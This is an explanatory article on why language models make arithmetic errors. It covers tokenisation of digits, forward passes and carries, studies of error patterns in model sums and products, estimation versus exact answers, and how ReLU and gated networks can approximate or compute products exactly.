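# Guesses and exact answers in language-model arithmetic, and the effect of how numbers are split into tokens

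## How a language model reads numbers and writes an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for sums, percentages and products. A pocket calculator gives exact answers within the limits of its display, but a language model sometimes gives a number of about the right size with a few digits wrong, which looks just like an exact answer.

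The errors persisted in models that did well at much harder mathematics. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of numbers, from one digit long to a hundred, and asked for only the answer. Without a calculating tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. By then models from Google and OpenAI had won medals at international mathematics competitions. Following one small sum from the typed text to the printed answer helps show how a model can do well at harder mathematics and still make these errors.

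### Place value and the carry

The example here is 36 + 59. In decimal notation the value of a digit depends on its place, so the 3 in 36 stands for three tens and the 6 for six ones. The school method starts at the right. Six and nine make 15, which is one ten and five ones, so the 5 stays in the ones column and the 1 moves to the tens column as the carry. Three tens, five tens and the carried ten make nine tens, so the answer is 95.

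When two numbers are added, the last digit of the answer depends only on their last digits. The first digit depends on everything to its right, because a carry may come from there. For example, 36 + 59 is 95, but if 59 is changed to 53, the ones column totals nine, nothing is carried, and the answer begins with an 8. In longer numbers one carry can cause another, as in 999 + 1, where adding 1 to the last column changes every digit.

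### From text to tokens to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits. The tokeniser then replaces each token with an ID number, which is the token's place in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model therefore receives 36 as one or more ID numbers rather than as a quantity.

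*How to count tokens with tiktoken* (Sanders, 2022), an OpenAI guide to the company's tokeniser, shows how it splits the text "2 + 2 = 4". The version that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used produces seven tokens, with the IDs 17, 489, 220, 17, 284, 220 and 19. The digit 2 has the ID 17, the digit 4 has 19, and a bare space has 220. Adding the IDs of the two 2s gives 34, but the ID of 4 is 19, so the model can't get the answer by adding IDs. In the older version for GPT-3, the two 2s have different IDs, 17 and 362, because the second token includes the space before the digit.

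GPT-4's tokeniser splits "36 + 59 =" into five tokens: 36, a plus sign with the space before it, another space, 59, and an equals sign with the space before it. Each number is a single token because this tokeniser has a token for every string of one, two or three digits (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Other models give every digit its own token, so 36 becomes a 3 followed by a 6.

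The network next replaces each ID with a vector, a list of numbers often called the token's embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, for machine translation. Each vector in that transformer had 512 entries. Training sets the values of these entries. Nobody arranges for the vector of 36 to lie between those of 35 and 37, so any such order comes from the training text.

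The design must also supply each token's position, because the network has no other way to account for token order. For example, in a model with one token per digit, the 3 in 36 and the 3 in 63 start as the same vector, and only their positions distinguish three tens from three ones.

### One forward pass

The vectors then go up through a stack of blocks with the same layout, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, say the stack may have from 12 to 96 or more blocks. They define a language model by its output, a probability for each possible next word or token. One run through the whole stack, from the vectors to the scores for one next token, is called a forward pass.

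Attention moves information between positions. At every position the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query there with the key at each position j, up to and including i itself:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A function called softmax, described below, turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output for position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so a high weight on one earlier position amounts to copying information from it. A layer has several such units, called heads (eight in the original design), which run in parallel, each with its own matrices. One head could in principle fetch the 36 while another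 fetches the 59.

Each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In "36+59=", the position of 36 has no information about the 59, so any adding has to happen at the 59 or later. The equals sign, for example, can draw on both numbers.

The feed-forward layer does the opposite kind of work. It takes one position at a time and transforms the vector there with no input from the neighbours. Vaswani and colleagues give the formula:

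FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The layer multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds constants, replaces every negative entry of the result with zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds constants again. Without the nonlinear middle step, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the layer could produce only weighted sums of its inputs plus a constant. A network needs a nonlinear step to compute a carry, because a carry is zero for every column total up to nine and one from ten upwards.

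Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the next layer works on the total. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, by the software engineer Videla, compares it to a scratchpad with no named variables. The comparison is fair as long as one remembers that the vector's entries have no labels either. If the number 36 is present halfway through the layers, it is a pattern across hundreds or thousands of entries, and researchers need special methods to find it.

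### From scores to a printed number

At the top of the stack the network multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix. The result is a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real vocabulary has many thousands of entries. After "36 + 59 =", the model uses the same calculation to assign a probability to every entry, including 95, wrong answers such as 94, 96 and 85, and every word and punctuation mark.

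The program that runs the model then picks one token. Greedy choice takes the most probable token, so the same text always leads to the same answer. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so a model that gives 95 a probability of 0.9 will still print something else about one time in ten. Dividing all the logits by a chosen number, called the temperature, changes these probabilities. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59. Tests of arithmetic often use greedy choice, as Singh and Strouse did, to keep random variation from sampling out of the results.

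The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text, then repeats the process on the longer text. A model with two-digit tokens writes 95 in one forward pass, while a model with one token per digit writes the 9, then runs a second pass with the 9 in its input to write the 5.

### Consequences for arithmetic

To add 36 and 59, an ordinary computer program stores each number as an integer and uses a circuit in the processor that adds integers. A language model has no integer data type and no circuit for adding integers. The chips that run it multiply and add an enormous quantity of numbers in every pass, but those numbers are the entries of vectors and matrices, not the 36 and 59 in the problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the company's model Claude "wasn't designed as a calculator" and was trained on text.

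Training adjusts the matrices to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text continues with 95 and the model gives 95 a probability of 0.2, the penalty is the same whether the model put the other 0.8 on 94 or on 12, even though 94 is much closer to the right number.

A language model without tools must work out an answer using only its own layers, but developers can give it a tool for calculating. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and it did far better than the models without tools, usually by writing a short Python script and reporting the result. It still made some mistakes, because it either skipped the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

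The number of those layers is fixed, so 2 + 2 and 4,738 × 6,251 go through the same stack, and each answer token gets one forward pass however hard the question is. How many digits the model must work out in a single pass depends on how many go into one token. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates this with 347 + 231 = 578. A model such as Llama 3 writes 578 as one token, so it chooses from a thousand candidates in a single pass. A model such as Qwen 2 writes 5, 7 and 8 in three passes and chooses from ten candidates each time. Doing more computation on the same question requires more tokens, which is one reason why written working helps. OpenAI's help page *What are tokens and how to count them?* lists "reasoning tokens" as a separate category for models that produce such steps before the final answer.

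The order in which a model writes digits also matters, because carries start from the lowest digit. People write numbers with the highest digit first, and a model that produces text from left to right does the same unless someone asks for another format. In Videla's example, 327 × 48 = 15696, someone working with pencil and paper finds the final 6 first and the leading 1 last, but the model has to start with the 1.

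### Two larger problems

The sum 36 + 59 is small enough that it may well have appeared many times in a model's training text. Two longer problems are harder for the model. The first, from Singh and Strouse, is 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536, and the school method solves it as follows.

| Column | Millions | Hundred thousands | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
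| First number | 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Second number | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Carry from the right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Column total | 11 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
| Written in the answer | 11 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

In the sum 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536, three columns add up to ten or more, and the carry from the leftmost column makes the answer one digit longer than either number being added. Without the commas, GPT-4's tokeniser splits the first number into 830, 208 and 0, the second into 352, 945 and 6, and the answer into 118, 315 and 36, so the answer's tokens cover different place values from those of the numbers being added.

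The other problem is a multiplication, 4,738 × 6,251 = 29,617,238. The school method multiplies 4,738 by each part of 6,251 and adds the results. The four results are 28,428,000 for the 6,000, 947,600 for the 200, 236,900 for the 50 and 4,738 for the 1. This takes sixteen products of single digits, with carries within the rows and in the final addition, and a model that answers directly writes down none of these steps.

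Anthropic mentions two obvious explanations for a model's correct answer to 36 + 59. The model may have memorised addition tables, or it may follow the school method internally. Memorisation could easily cover sums this small, because there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are 81 trillion pairs of seven-digit numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on a little over 15 trillion tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin, so its training text could not have listed all those sums even if it had contained nothing else. A model that repeatedly gets such sums right must be doing something other than looking them up. It might be using a sound procedure, or a rough one that usually gives the right digits.

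Bie and colleagues found that models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. This would be odd if arithmetic were the only difficulty, since longer numbers only add columns. The tokeniser is an obvious possible cause, because it groups the digits before the network processes them. But carries, the order in which digits are written and the fixed number of layers would cause problems under any tokeniser, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the way numbers are split.

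## Guesses, estimates and exact answers

An exact answer has every digit right. For 4,738 × 6,251, it is 29,617,238. Someone who needs only the rough size can round the factors to 5,000 and 6,000 and say "about 30 million". This is an estimate, an answer meant to be close in value but not necessarily right in every digit. It is 1.3 per cent too high. Rounding raised the first factor by 5.5 per cent and lowered the second by 4 per cent, so the errors mostly cancelled.

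A guess is an answer that someone gives without doing the calculation that would settle it, even if the answer turns out to be right. Whether a number is a guess depends on how a person or a model reached it, so nobody can recognise a guess from the number alone. A pupil who works out most of the product, runs out of time and fills in the last two digits without calculating them has guessed those digits, even if the result is 29,617,238. The estimate of 30 million was not a guess, because it came from correctly multiplying rounded numbers.

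People usually mark an estimate with a word such as "about" or with a row of zeros. A number such as 29,217,238 in a language model's output has neither mark, even if it is an estimate.

### Measuring how wrong an answer is

The simplest measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers in which every digit is right. It treats all wrong answers alike. Two other measures distinguish between wrong answers, but their results can be completely different from each other.

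Take 29,217,238 and 69,617,238. Each has one wrong digit. In 29,217,238 the mistake is in the hundred-thousands place, so the answer is 400,000 too low, or about 1.35 per cent. In 69,617,238 it is in the first digit, so the answer is 40 million too high, or 135 per cent. Meanwhile the estimate, written out as 30,000,000, has all eight digits wrong and is closer to the truth than either of them. The percentages here are relative errors, which divide the size of the miss by the right answer:

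relative error = |ŷ − y| / |y|

where y is the right answer and ŷ is the model's answer.

One absurdly large answer can dominate the average relative error over a whole test, so *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) capped the error at 10, or 1,000 per cent, and gave the same score to any reply without a number. Mistakes in the final digits, however, barely affect relative error. If a model prints 29,617,239 and is off by one, its relative error is about 0.000003 per cent, although exact match scores the answer the same as any other wrong one.

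Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, proposed a score called log-sMAPE to make late mistakes visible. It starts from an older measure, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

sMAPE = |ŷ − y| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

For a close answer the bottom line is about twice y, so sMAPE is about half the relative error. Each further leading digit that a model gets right shrinks it roughly tenfold. The new score therefore takes the logarithm, which turns each tenfold improvement into one equal step, and divides by M, the largest number of significant digits in the test:

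log-sMAPE = min(1, −log₁₀(sMAPE) / M)

When the answer is exact, a tiny constant in the full formula keeps the logarithm defined, and the score is 1. Kreitner and colleagues used numbers of up to 15 significant digits, so they set M to 15. With that setting, a score of 0.2 means that roughly the first three digits are right. The table below uses M = 8 because the product here has eight digits.

| Answer | Exact match | Wrong digits | Relative error | log-sMAPE (M = 8) |
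|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,617,238 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 29,617,239 | no | 1 | 0.000003% | 0.97 |
| 30,000,000 | no | 8 | 1.3% | 0.27 |
| 29,217,238 | no | 1 | 1.35% | 0.27 |
| 69,617,238 | no | 1 | 135% | 0.05 |

The score measures how close a guess is in value and expresses that closeness in digits. It usually agrees with the share of leading digits that are correct, except near round numbers, where a small change in value can change every digit. The score is close to that share for 29,217,238, which has two of its eight digits right before the first mistake, but 30,000,000 gets the same score even though its first digit is wrong.

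### Wrong answers to sums

Suppose a model stored each number as a single quantity, added the quantities with a little noise, and printed the nearest whole number. Its wrong answers would then cluster around the right one, so it would miss by 1 more often than by 10.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, with totals below 1,000 so that each answer was a single token. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit, so they looked like the right answer as strings of digits even when they were far from it in value. In the paper's example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to print 633 or 823 than 831 or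 834.

The 80 per cent figure alone does not rule out noise around the true value, because an answer that is off by one usually has a single wrong digit. Noise is a much weaker explanation for the errors that are multiples of 10 and 100. If it were strong enough to turn 833 into 633, it should also produce many answers like 790 or 861, in which several digits change.

Levy and Geva's other task supports the same conclusion. They asked the model which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. Each digit position had between 4,400 and 4,500 pairs. The model chose wrongly for 6 per cent of the pairs that differed in the units, 3 per cent in the tens and 8 per cent in the hundreds. A model comparing noisy quantities should have made the fewest errors on pairs that differed in the hundreds, because those numbers are at least 100 apart,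 but this model made the most errors on them.

OpenAI's GPT-4o made too few mistakes on short sums for this kind of analysis, so Levy and Geva gave it sums of at least 15 numbers. Most of its wrong answers were again off by a multiple of 10. They concluded that these models probably represent a number digit by digit. Such a code would also be less sensitive to noise. If a model represents 120 as a single quantity, an error of 1 per cent can turn it into 121, but an error of 1 per cent in the code for a single digit is too small to change that digit.

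Noise may still act within a single column. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how the model Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, using 10,000 problems. A typical mistake was a digit off by one. Their explanation is that the model represents the carry as a continuous signal. In 123 + 392 + 136, for instance, the tens column totals 14 and the ones column totals 11, so the signal for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole part, 1. If the signal is 0.98, a little noise can push it past 1, and the model then carries when it shouldn't.

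If the tens digit is off by one, the answer is off by exactly 10, so this account predicts some of the errors in multiples of 10 that Levy and Geva saw. It explains 633 in place of 833 less well, because the hundreds digit is off by two. It still places the noise in the carry for one column, which is very different from noise around the whole answer.

Models nevertheless contain some information about overall size. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers read approximate values of two numbers from a model's internal vectors and added those values themselves. The totals were rarely exact but stayed close to the truth, while the models' own printed answers could be far off. The experiment shows that the information needed for an estimate was available, but leaves open whether the model used it.

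Closeness in value also matters when a comparison involves units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Across 5,000 comparisons, accuracy was high for distant pairs and fell sharply for near-equal ones. Noisy estimates of the quantities would produce the same pattern, but Sasaki and colleagues could predict the models' choices better from two separate clues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. These clues always conflict when two quantities in different units are nearly equal, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m, where 110 is the larger numeral but the metre is the larger unit.

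On very long sums, some wrong answers are far from the right one even when compared as strings of digits. Bie and colleagues counted the fewest digits one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each wrong answer. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, the counts for most models had two peaks, one at a few changes and one at many. Mistakes with borderline carries made up much of the low peak, and much of the high peak came from misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but an answer that shifts one number by one place begins 567900, and none of those six digits matches the correct digit in the same position. Carry and misalignment mistakes together accounted for 92.4 per cent of errors for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

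### Wrong answers to products

Early evidence on multiplication suggested that models could get the approximate size of a product right but not its exact value. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B two solved examples and then a new product to answer without writing out intermediate steps. They ran each problem repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the results over ten problems of each size. For products of two five-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 assigned an average probability of 0.86 to the correct first digit but only 0.13 to the correct last digit.

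An exact procedure would show the opposite pattern, because the last digit of a product, like that of a sum, is the easiest to find. The last digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064 depends only on 2 × 2. The first digit can depend on the very last digits of the factors. Gambardella and colleagues give the example of 31622776601683793319, whose square begins with a 9, while the square of the next whole number begins with a 1. They suspected that the models round the factors, since 600 × 400 = 240,000 is easy and has the right first digit, but they didn't look inside the models to check. They also found that supplying the correct earlier digits raised the figure for the last digit from 0.13 to 0.43, although the last digit doesn't depend on them.

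A newer study, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), complicates the idea of rounding. It tested five small models on 16,991 products, from one-digit by one-digit up to three-digit by four-digit. The prompt was little more than the problem and an equals sign, and the models had ten tokens for the answer. Accuracy ranged from 25.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8 per cent for Qwen3.5 0.8B. The larger Qwen3.5 2B got 56.4 per cent right, and its wrong answers had an average relative error of 1.1 per cent. Its failed attempts at an exact answer were therefore, on average, about as accurate as rounding 29,617,238 to 30 million.

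The low digits of those wrong answers still followed a pattern. Qwen3.5 2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and 92.7 per cent of the wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance. If the correct tens digit is 3, for example, the model usually prints 1, 5, 7 or 9 when it misses. Rounding the factors and filling the remaining places with arbitrary digits would not produce this pattern, so the model must do some calculation for the tens column even when it gets the digit wrong. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, by contrast, 64 and 85 per cent of the errors were off by one, much as in long addition.

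The effect varied too much between models to generalise from it. It was weaker in Qwen3.5 0.8B, at 69.5 per cent, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Bolton and colleagues think those two models may have been too inaccurate to show it.

Training on multiplication also changes which digits a model gets right. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on between 6,480 and 64,800 products of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was high for digits at both ends of the answer and low for those in the middle, so the last digit was no longer a weak point. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a transformer trained on four-digit multiplication learned the outermost digits first and worked inwards. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) found the same weakness in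 the middle of binary products.

The middle digits of 29,617,238 are 1 and 7. Replacing the 1 with a 0 or a 2 changes the product by only 0.03 per cent. A model that calculates the digits at both ends correctly but gets the middle ones wrong will therefore be very close to the exact answer without estimating, so a small relative error is weak evidence that a model estimated its answer.

### Asking for an estimate

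All of those tests required exact answers. Far fewer have required estimates, and the closest large one covers mental shortcuts. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,800 multiple-choice problems with numbers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 digits. Each problem came in a version with a good shortcut, one where the shortcut helped only partly, and a control with none. They prompted five models either to reason step by step or to use "only easy calculations" and rely on "mathematical intuition, number sense, and estimation".

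The prompt led the models to use shortcuts more often. On four-digit problems with a good shortcut, the share of replies that used one rose from 20–39 per cent to 68–86 per cent. The effect on accuracy depended on the model. With eight-digit numbers, GPT-4.1 mini went from 80 to 95 per cent correct and Qwen3 30B from 57 to 74, while Qwen3 8B stayed at 70 and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62 to 57. All five models tested are small or older, so newer ones may well do better.

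*SenseMath* is only partly a test of estimation. The models could write brief reasoning before they answered, and the answer choices were often very close together. For 98 × 34, the choices were 3,322, 3,342, 3,332 and 3,352. The estimate 100 × 34 = 3,400 is too rough to distinguish between them, so the solver also has to subtract 2 × 34, which gives the exact answer, 3,332. One of the eight categories had products that a solver could approximate by rounding to powers of ten. The estimation prompt didn't improve GPT-4o mini's results in that category, and the model's score on eight-digit problems fell by 2 percentage points.

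The models were worse at judging when an estimate would do than at making one. Zhuang and colleagues asked whether each problem had a much faster solution than step-by-step calculation, and GPT-4o mini answered yes every time, including for all control problems. They also had the models write new problems suited to a shortcut and give exact answers. Between 30 and 49 per cent of those answers were wrong, depending on the model, and Zhuang and colleagues attributed such failures to models confusing their own estimates with exact answers. For example, GPT-4.1 mini rounded both factors of 1,980 × 2,050 to 2,000 and gave the product as 4,000,000. This was a good estimate, about 1.5 per cent below the exact product of 4,059,000, but the task required an exact answer.

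Other researchers have tested models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a real-world quantity that nobody has looked up. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) measures errors in powers of ten and accepts an answer within half a power, a factor of about three either way. The median error of the small models it covers was 1.86 powers of ten, a factor of about 70. That is poor, but Fermi problems depend on facts and assumptions about the world as well as on arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence of how well the same models could approximate a product of two given numbers.

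Researchers seem to have paid very little attention to the simplest test, which is to ask a model for a rough value of 4,738 × 6,251 without intermediate steps, score the reply by relative error, and then ask the same model for the exact product. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether models can estimate on request in a single step or whether their near misses result from trying to be exact.

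### Does a near miss count?

In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) argued that arithmetic gives "no partial credit for coming close", using the example 47,323 × 19,223 = 909,690,029. He was responding to a paper about MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. MathGLM got 85.16 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43 per cent for ChatGPT. Marcus compared it instead with a pocket calculator, which gets them all right. MathGLM's accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and he took this as evidence that such models do well on problems similar to their training examples but never learn the procedure itself.

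The scores he quoted are now badly out of date. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal web test, asked 67 models for seven products, five times each, the largest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had each got all 35 answers right. The best models can now get large products exactly right, but seven products with such regular digits can't show that a model has a general procedure.

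Marcus is right about credit for the task he chose, because someone who needs every digit of 47,323 × 19,223 gains nothing from an answer that is 1 per cent off. But many uses need only the approximate size, and schools teach estimation as a skill in its own right. *Checking Multiplication by Estimation* (2004), a worksheet from New Zealand's Numeracy Development Projects, has pupils judge completed multiplications without a calculator. One of them is 8888 × 42 = 17,776. This must be wrong, since 9,000 × 40 is 360,000. Someone has multiplied 8888 by 2 and forgotten the 40.

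The same check would immediately show that 69,617,238 is the wrong answer to 4,738 × 6,251, but it would miss the error in 29,217,238. The worksheet accounts for this by letting pupils mark an answer "Definitely wrong" or "Correct or near to correct", with no box for an answer that is certainly right.

The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) distinguishes two abilities. One is a sense of what a numeral stands for, including its size and its order among other numbers. The other is carrying out an arithmetic procedure correctly, even on numbers longer than those in training. Ni argues that a model could have either ability without the other. The division comes from the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene's account of human number sense, which pairs an approximate system with an exact, symbolic one. It is a way of sorting the evidence rather than a discovery about how networks work,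 but it fits the results on multiplication, where models' answers are often close but not exact.

It also suggests a fairer rule for partial credit, which is to take into account whether an answer is presented as an estimate or as exact. "About 30 million" and an unqualified 29,217,238 miss the product by nearly the same amount, but only the first is true, because the second is presented as exact.

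## Why a network of nonlinear functions approximates, and when it can be exact

A simple argument suggests that a language model should only ever get close to the right answer in arithmetic. It has four steps:

1. A neural network combines many simple nonlinear functions, and the theorems about such combinations promise closeness to a target function, not equality with it.
2. A network made of straight-line pieces can't equal a curved function such as x × y over a whole range of numbers, however large the network is.
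3. Training reduces the average error and stops before the error reaches zero.
4. Arithmetic requires every digit, so an answer with a small error is still wrong.

A network that only approximates can still pick the right digit every time, because digits are separate symbols rather than points on a continuous scale. The conclusion that such a network can't do exact arithmetic therefore doesn't follow, though each step of the argument is roughly true. The argument does hold for a model that stores a whole number as one quantity, because that quantity would need far more precision than a model's internal values have.

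### Closeness and equality

The simplest kind of network has one hidden layer. It applies the same nonlinear function to many weighted sums of its inputs, then outputs a weighted sum of the results. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved that such a network can approximate practically any function "to any desired degree of accuracy" if it has enough hidden units. For a given function, some network is accurate to within 0.01, but accuracy to within 0.001 may require a larger one.

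*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical theorems give no rate at which the error shrinks as the network grows. It cites a later bound by Barron, who showed that for one class of functions the typical error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units. If the error falls only as fast as this bound guarantees, each additional correct decimal digit requires 100 times as many units.

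None of these theorems rules out an exact result. The sum x + y is a weighted sum with both weights equal to one, so a network can compute it exactly without any nonlinear function. If a model represented 36 and 59 as single quantities, adding them would be easier than converting the digits into quantities and the total back into digits.

### A product made of straight pieces

A finite network of ReLUs can't multiply exactly throughout any range of real numbers. A ReLU, the nonlinear step in the original transformer, is the function max(0, x), and its graph is two straight lines that meet at a bend. Adding ReLUs together, or feeding one into another, produces more bends but never a curve. The graph of x × y is curved, since the product equals x² wherever the two factors are the same.

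It can get close very cheaply, though. Yarotsky (2016) proved how fast the gap closes as a network gets deeper. His construction starts from a single tooth, a function g that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the second half. Three ReLUs can produce it. Feeding g into itself gives two teeth, then four, then eight. Subtracting these sawteeth from x, each with a quarter of the previous weight, gives an approximation to the square:

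x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

Here gₘ is g applied m times. For x = 0.3, where the square is 0.09, one application gives 0.15, two give 0.1 and three give 0.09375. The error is never more than 1/4ᵐ⁺¹, so each further layer of folding cuts the worst case to a quarter. Products then follow from squares:

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this link between sawteeth and squares to explain how deep networks approximate polynomials. Depth keeps the network small. Fourteen folds take 42 ReLUs and produce 16,384 straight pieces, while a network with one hidden layer gains only one piece per ReLU and needs more than 11,000 of them to match that accuracy. Products are also an easy case. Yarotsky proved that when a function is known only to be smooth, a ReLU network's error can't in general shrink faster than a power law in the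 network's size, whatever its depth.

The straight pieces in this construction meet exactly on the curve, at evenly spaced points. With 14 folds those points are the multiples of 1/16,384. Suppose the network divides 4,738, 6,251 and their total, 10,989, by 16,384. All three results are such points, so the three squares come out exactly right:

(120,758,121 − 22,448,644 − 39,075,001) / 2 = 29,617,238

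The network gives the wrong product for nearly all pairs of real numbers in its range, but if the computer does not round its calculations, it gives the exact product for this pair and every other pair of whole numbers whose sum is at most 16,384.

Current models can also multiply without straight pieces. Many of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, use gated feed-forward layers, in which each unit multiplies one weighted sum by a nonlinear function of another. A common choice is swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which has the convenient property that swish(x) − swish(−x) = x. Two gated units can therefore produce an exact product:

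y · swish(x) − y · swish(−x) = xy

Attention also multiplies, because it scales each value by a weight that depends on other parts of the text. Those weights must add up to one, so a head produces a weighted average rather than the product of two arbitrary numbers. A model with gated layers can compute x × y exactly, apart from rounding in the hardware, but training may not find the parameters that do this.

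### Whole numbers in, digits out

Suppose a network computes 36 + 59 as 95.3. If the next step rounds to the nearest whole number, the answer is exactly 95. Rounding removes any error smaller than half a unit. A language model does something similar when it outputs the token with the highest logit, because the logits can be off by a fair amount without changing which one is highest.

Rounding can happen inside the network too. In school addition, the total s of a column, including any carry into it, lies between 0 and 19. Two ReLUs give the carry out of the column:

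carry = max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10)

The carry is 0 for every whole number up to 9 and 1 from 10 upwards. The digit to write is s − 10 × carry. This rule is exact at whole numbers, even though its graph has a ramp between 9 and 10. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Liu, 2026) used this kind of construction, with three ReLUs for the digit and two more for the carry.

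A small change lets the same two units remove noise:

carry = 2 max(0, s − 9.25) − 2 max(0, s − 9.75)

Now a 9 represented as 9.2 still gives exactly 0, and a 10 represented as 9.8 still gives exactly 1, because the values on either side of the threshold are a full unit apart. The gap is much smaller in the carry signal that Wen and colleagues described in Qwen3-4B, where the lower columns contribute tenths and hundredths. There, 0.99 must produce no carry and 1.00 must produce one, and the gap shrinks with every further column. The weights that Liu's model learned follow a similar pattern, with a ratio of roughly 1:10:100 across neighbouring positions.

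Inputs are also discrete. In principle, a network with one hidden layer can fit any finite list of questions and answers exactly, if its function has enough bends to pass through every point. But such a network is only a lookup table, so it doesn't help with questions outside the list.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, ran an early test of whether a small transformer does more than memorize a table of answers. They trained models of 701,000 parameters to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary with the lowest digit first, and held back a quarter of the 16,384 possible pairs from training. After about 50 passes through the training data for addition and 250 for multiplication, the models got almost all of the held-back pairs right.

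A control experiment replaced the answers to the additions with random strings of the same length, so the model could only memorise. After 1,000 passes through the training data, it had learned 87.8 per cent of the training strings and made no progress on the held-back ones. The model had learned the rule for addition much more easily than it learned a table of random answers of the same size.

Maltoni and Ferrara also explained why smooth interpolation between examples can't work on the digits directly. In binary, 1 + 126 is 01111111 and 1 + 127 is 10000000, so raising one input by one changes all eight digits of the answer, even though its value only rises from 127 to 128. They proposed that the model turns the digits into values, does a smooth calculation on the values, and turns the result back into digits.

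Their error figures don't settle whether this is right. The average miss on the held-back pairs was 0 for addition and 1.3 for multiplication, where products go up to 16,129. The 1.3 could equally come from many near misses or from a handful of answers that were far off, because one answer with the wrong binary digit in the 4,096 place would add 1 to the average over 4,096 pairs. For larger models, the errors in multiples of 10 and 100 that Levy and Geva found are evidence against one shared value.

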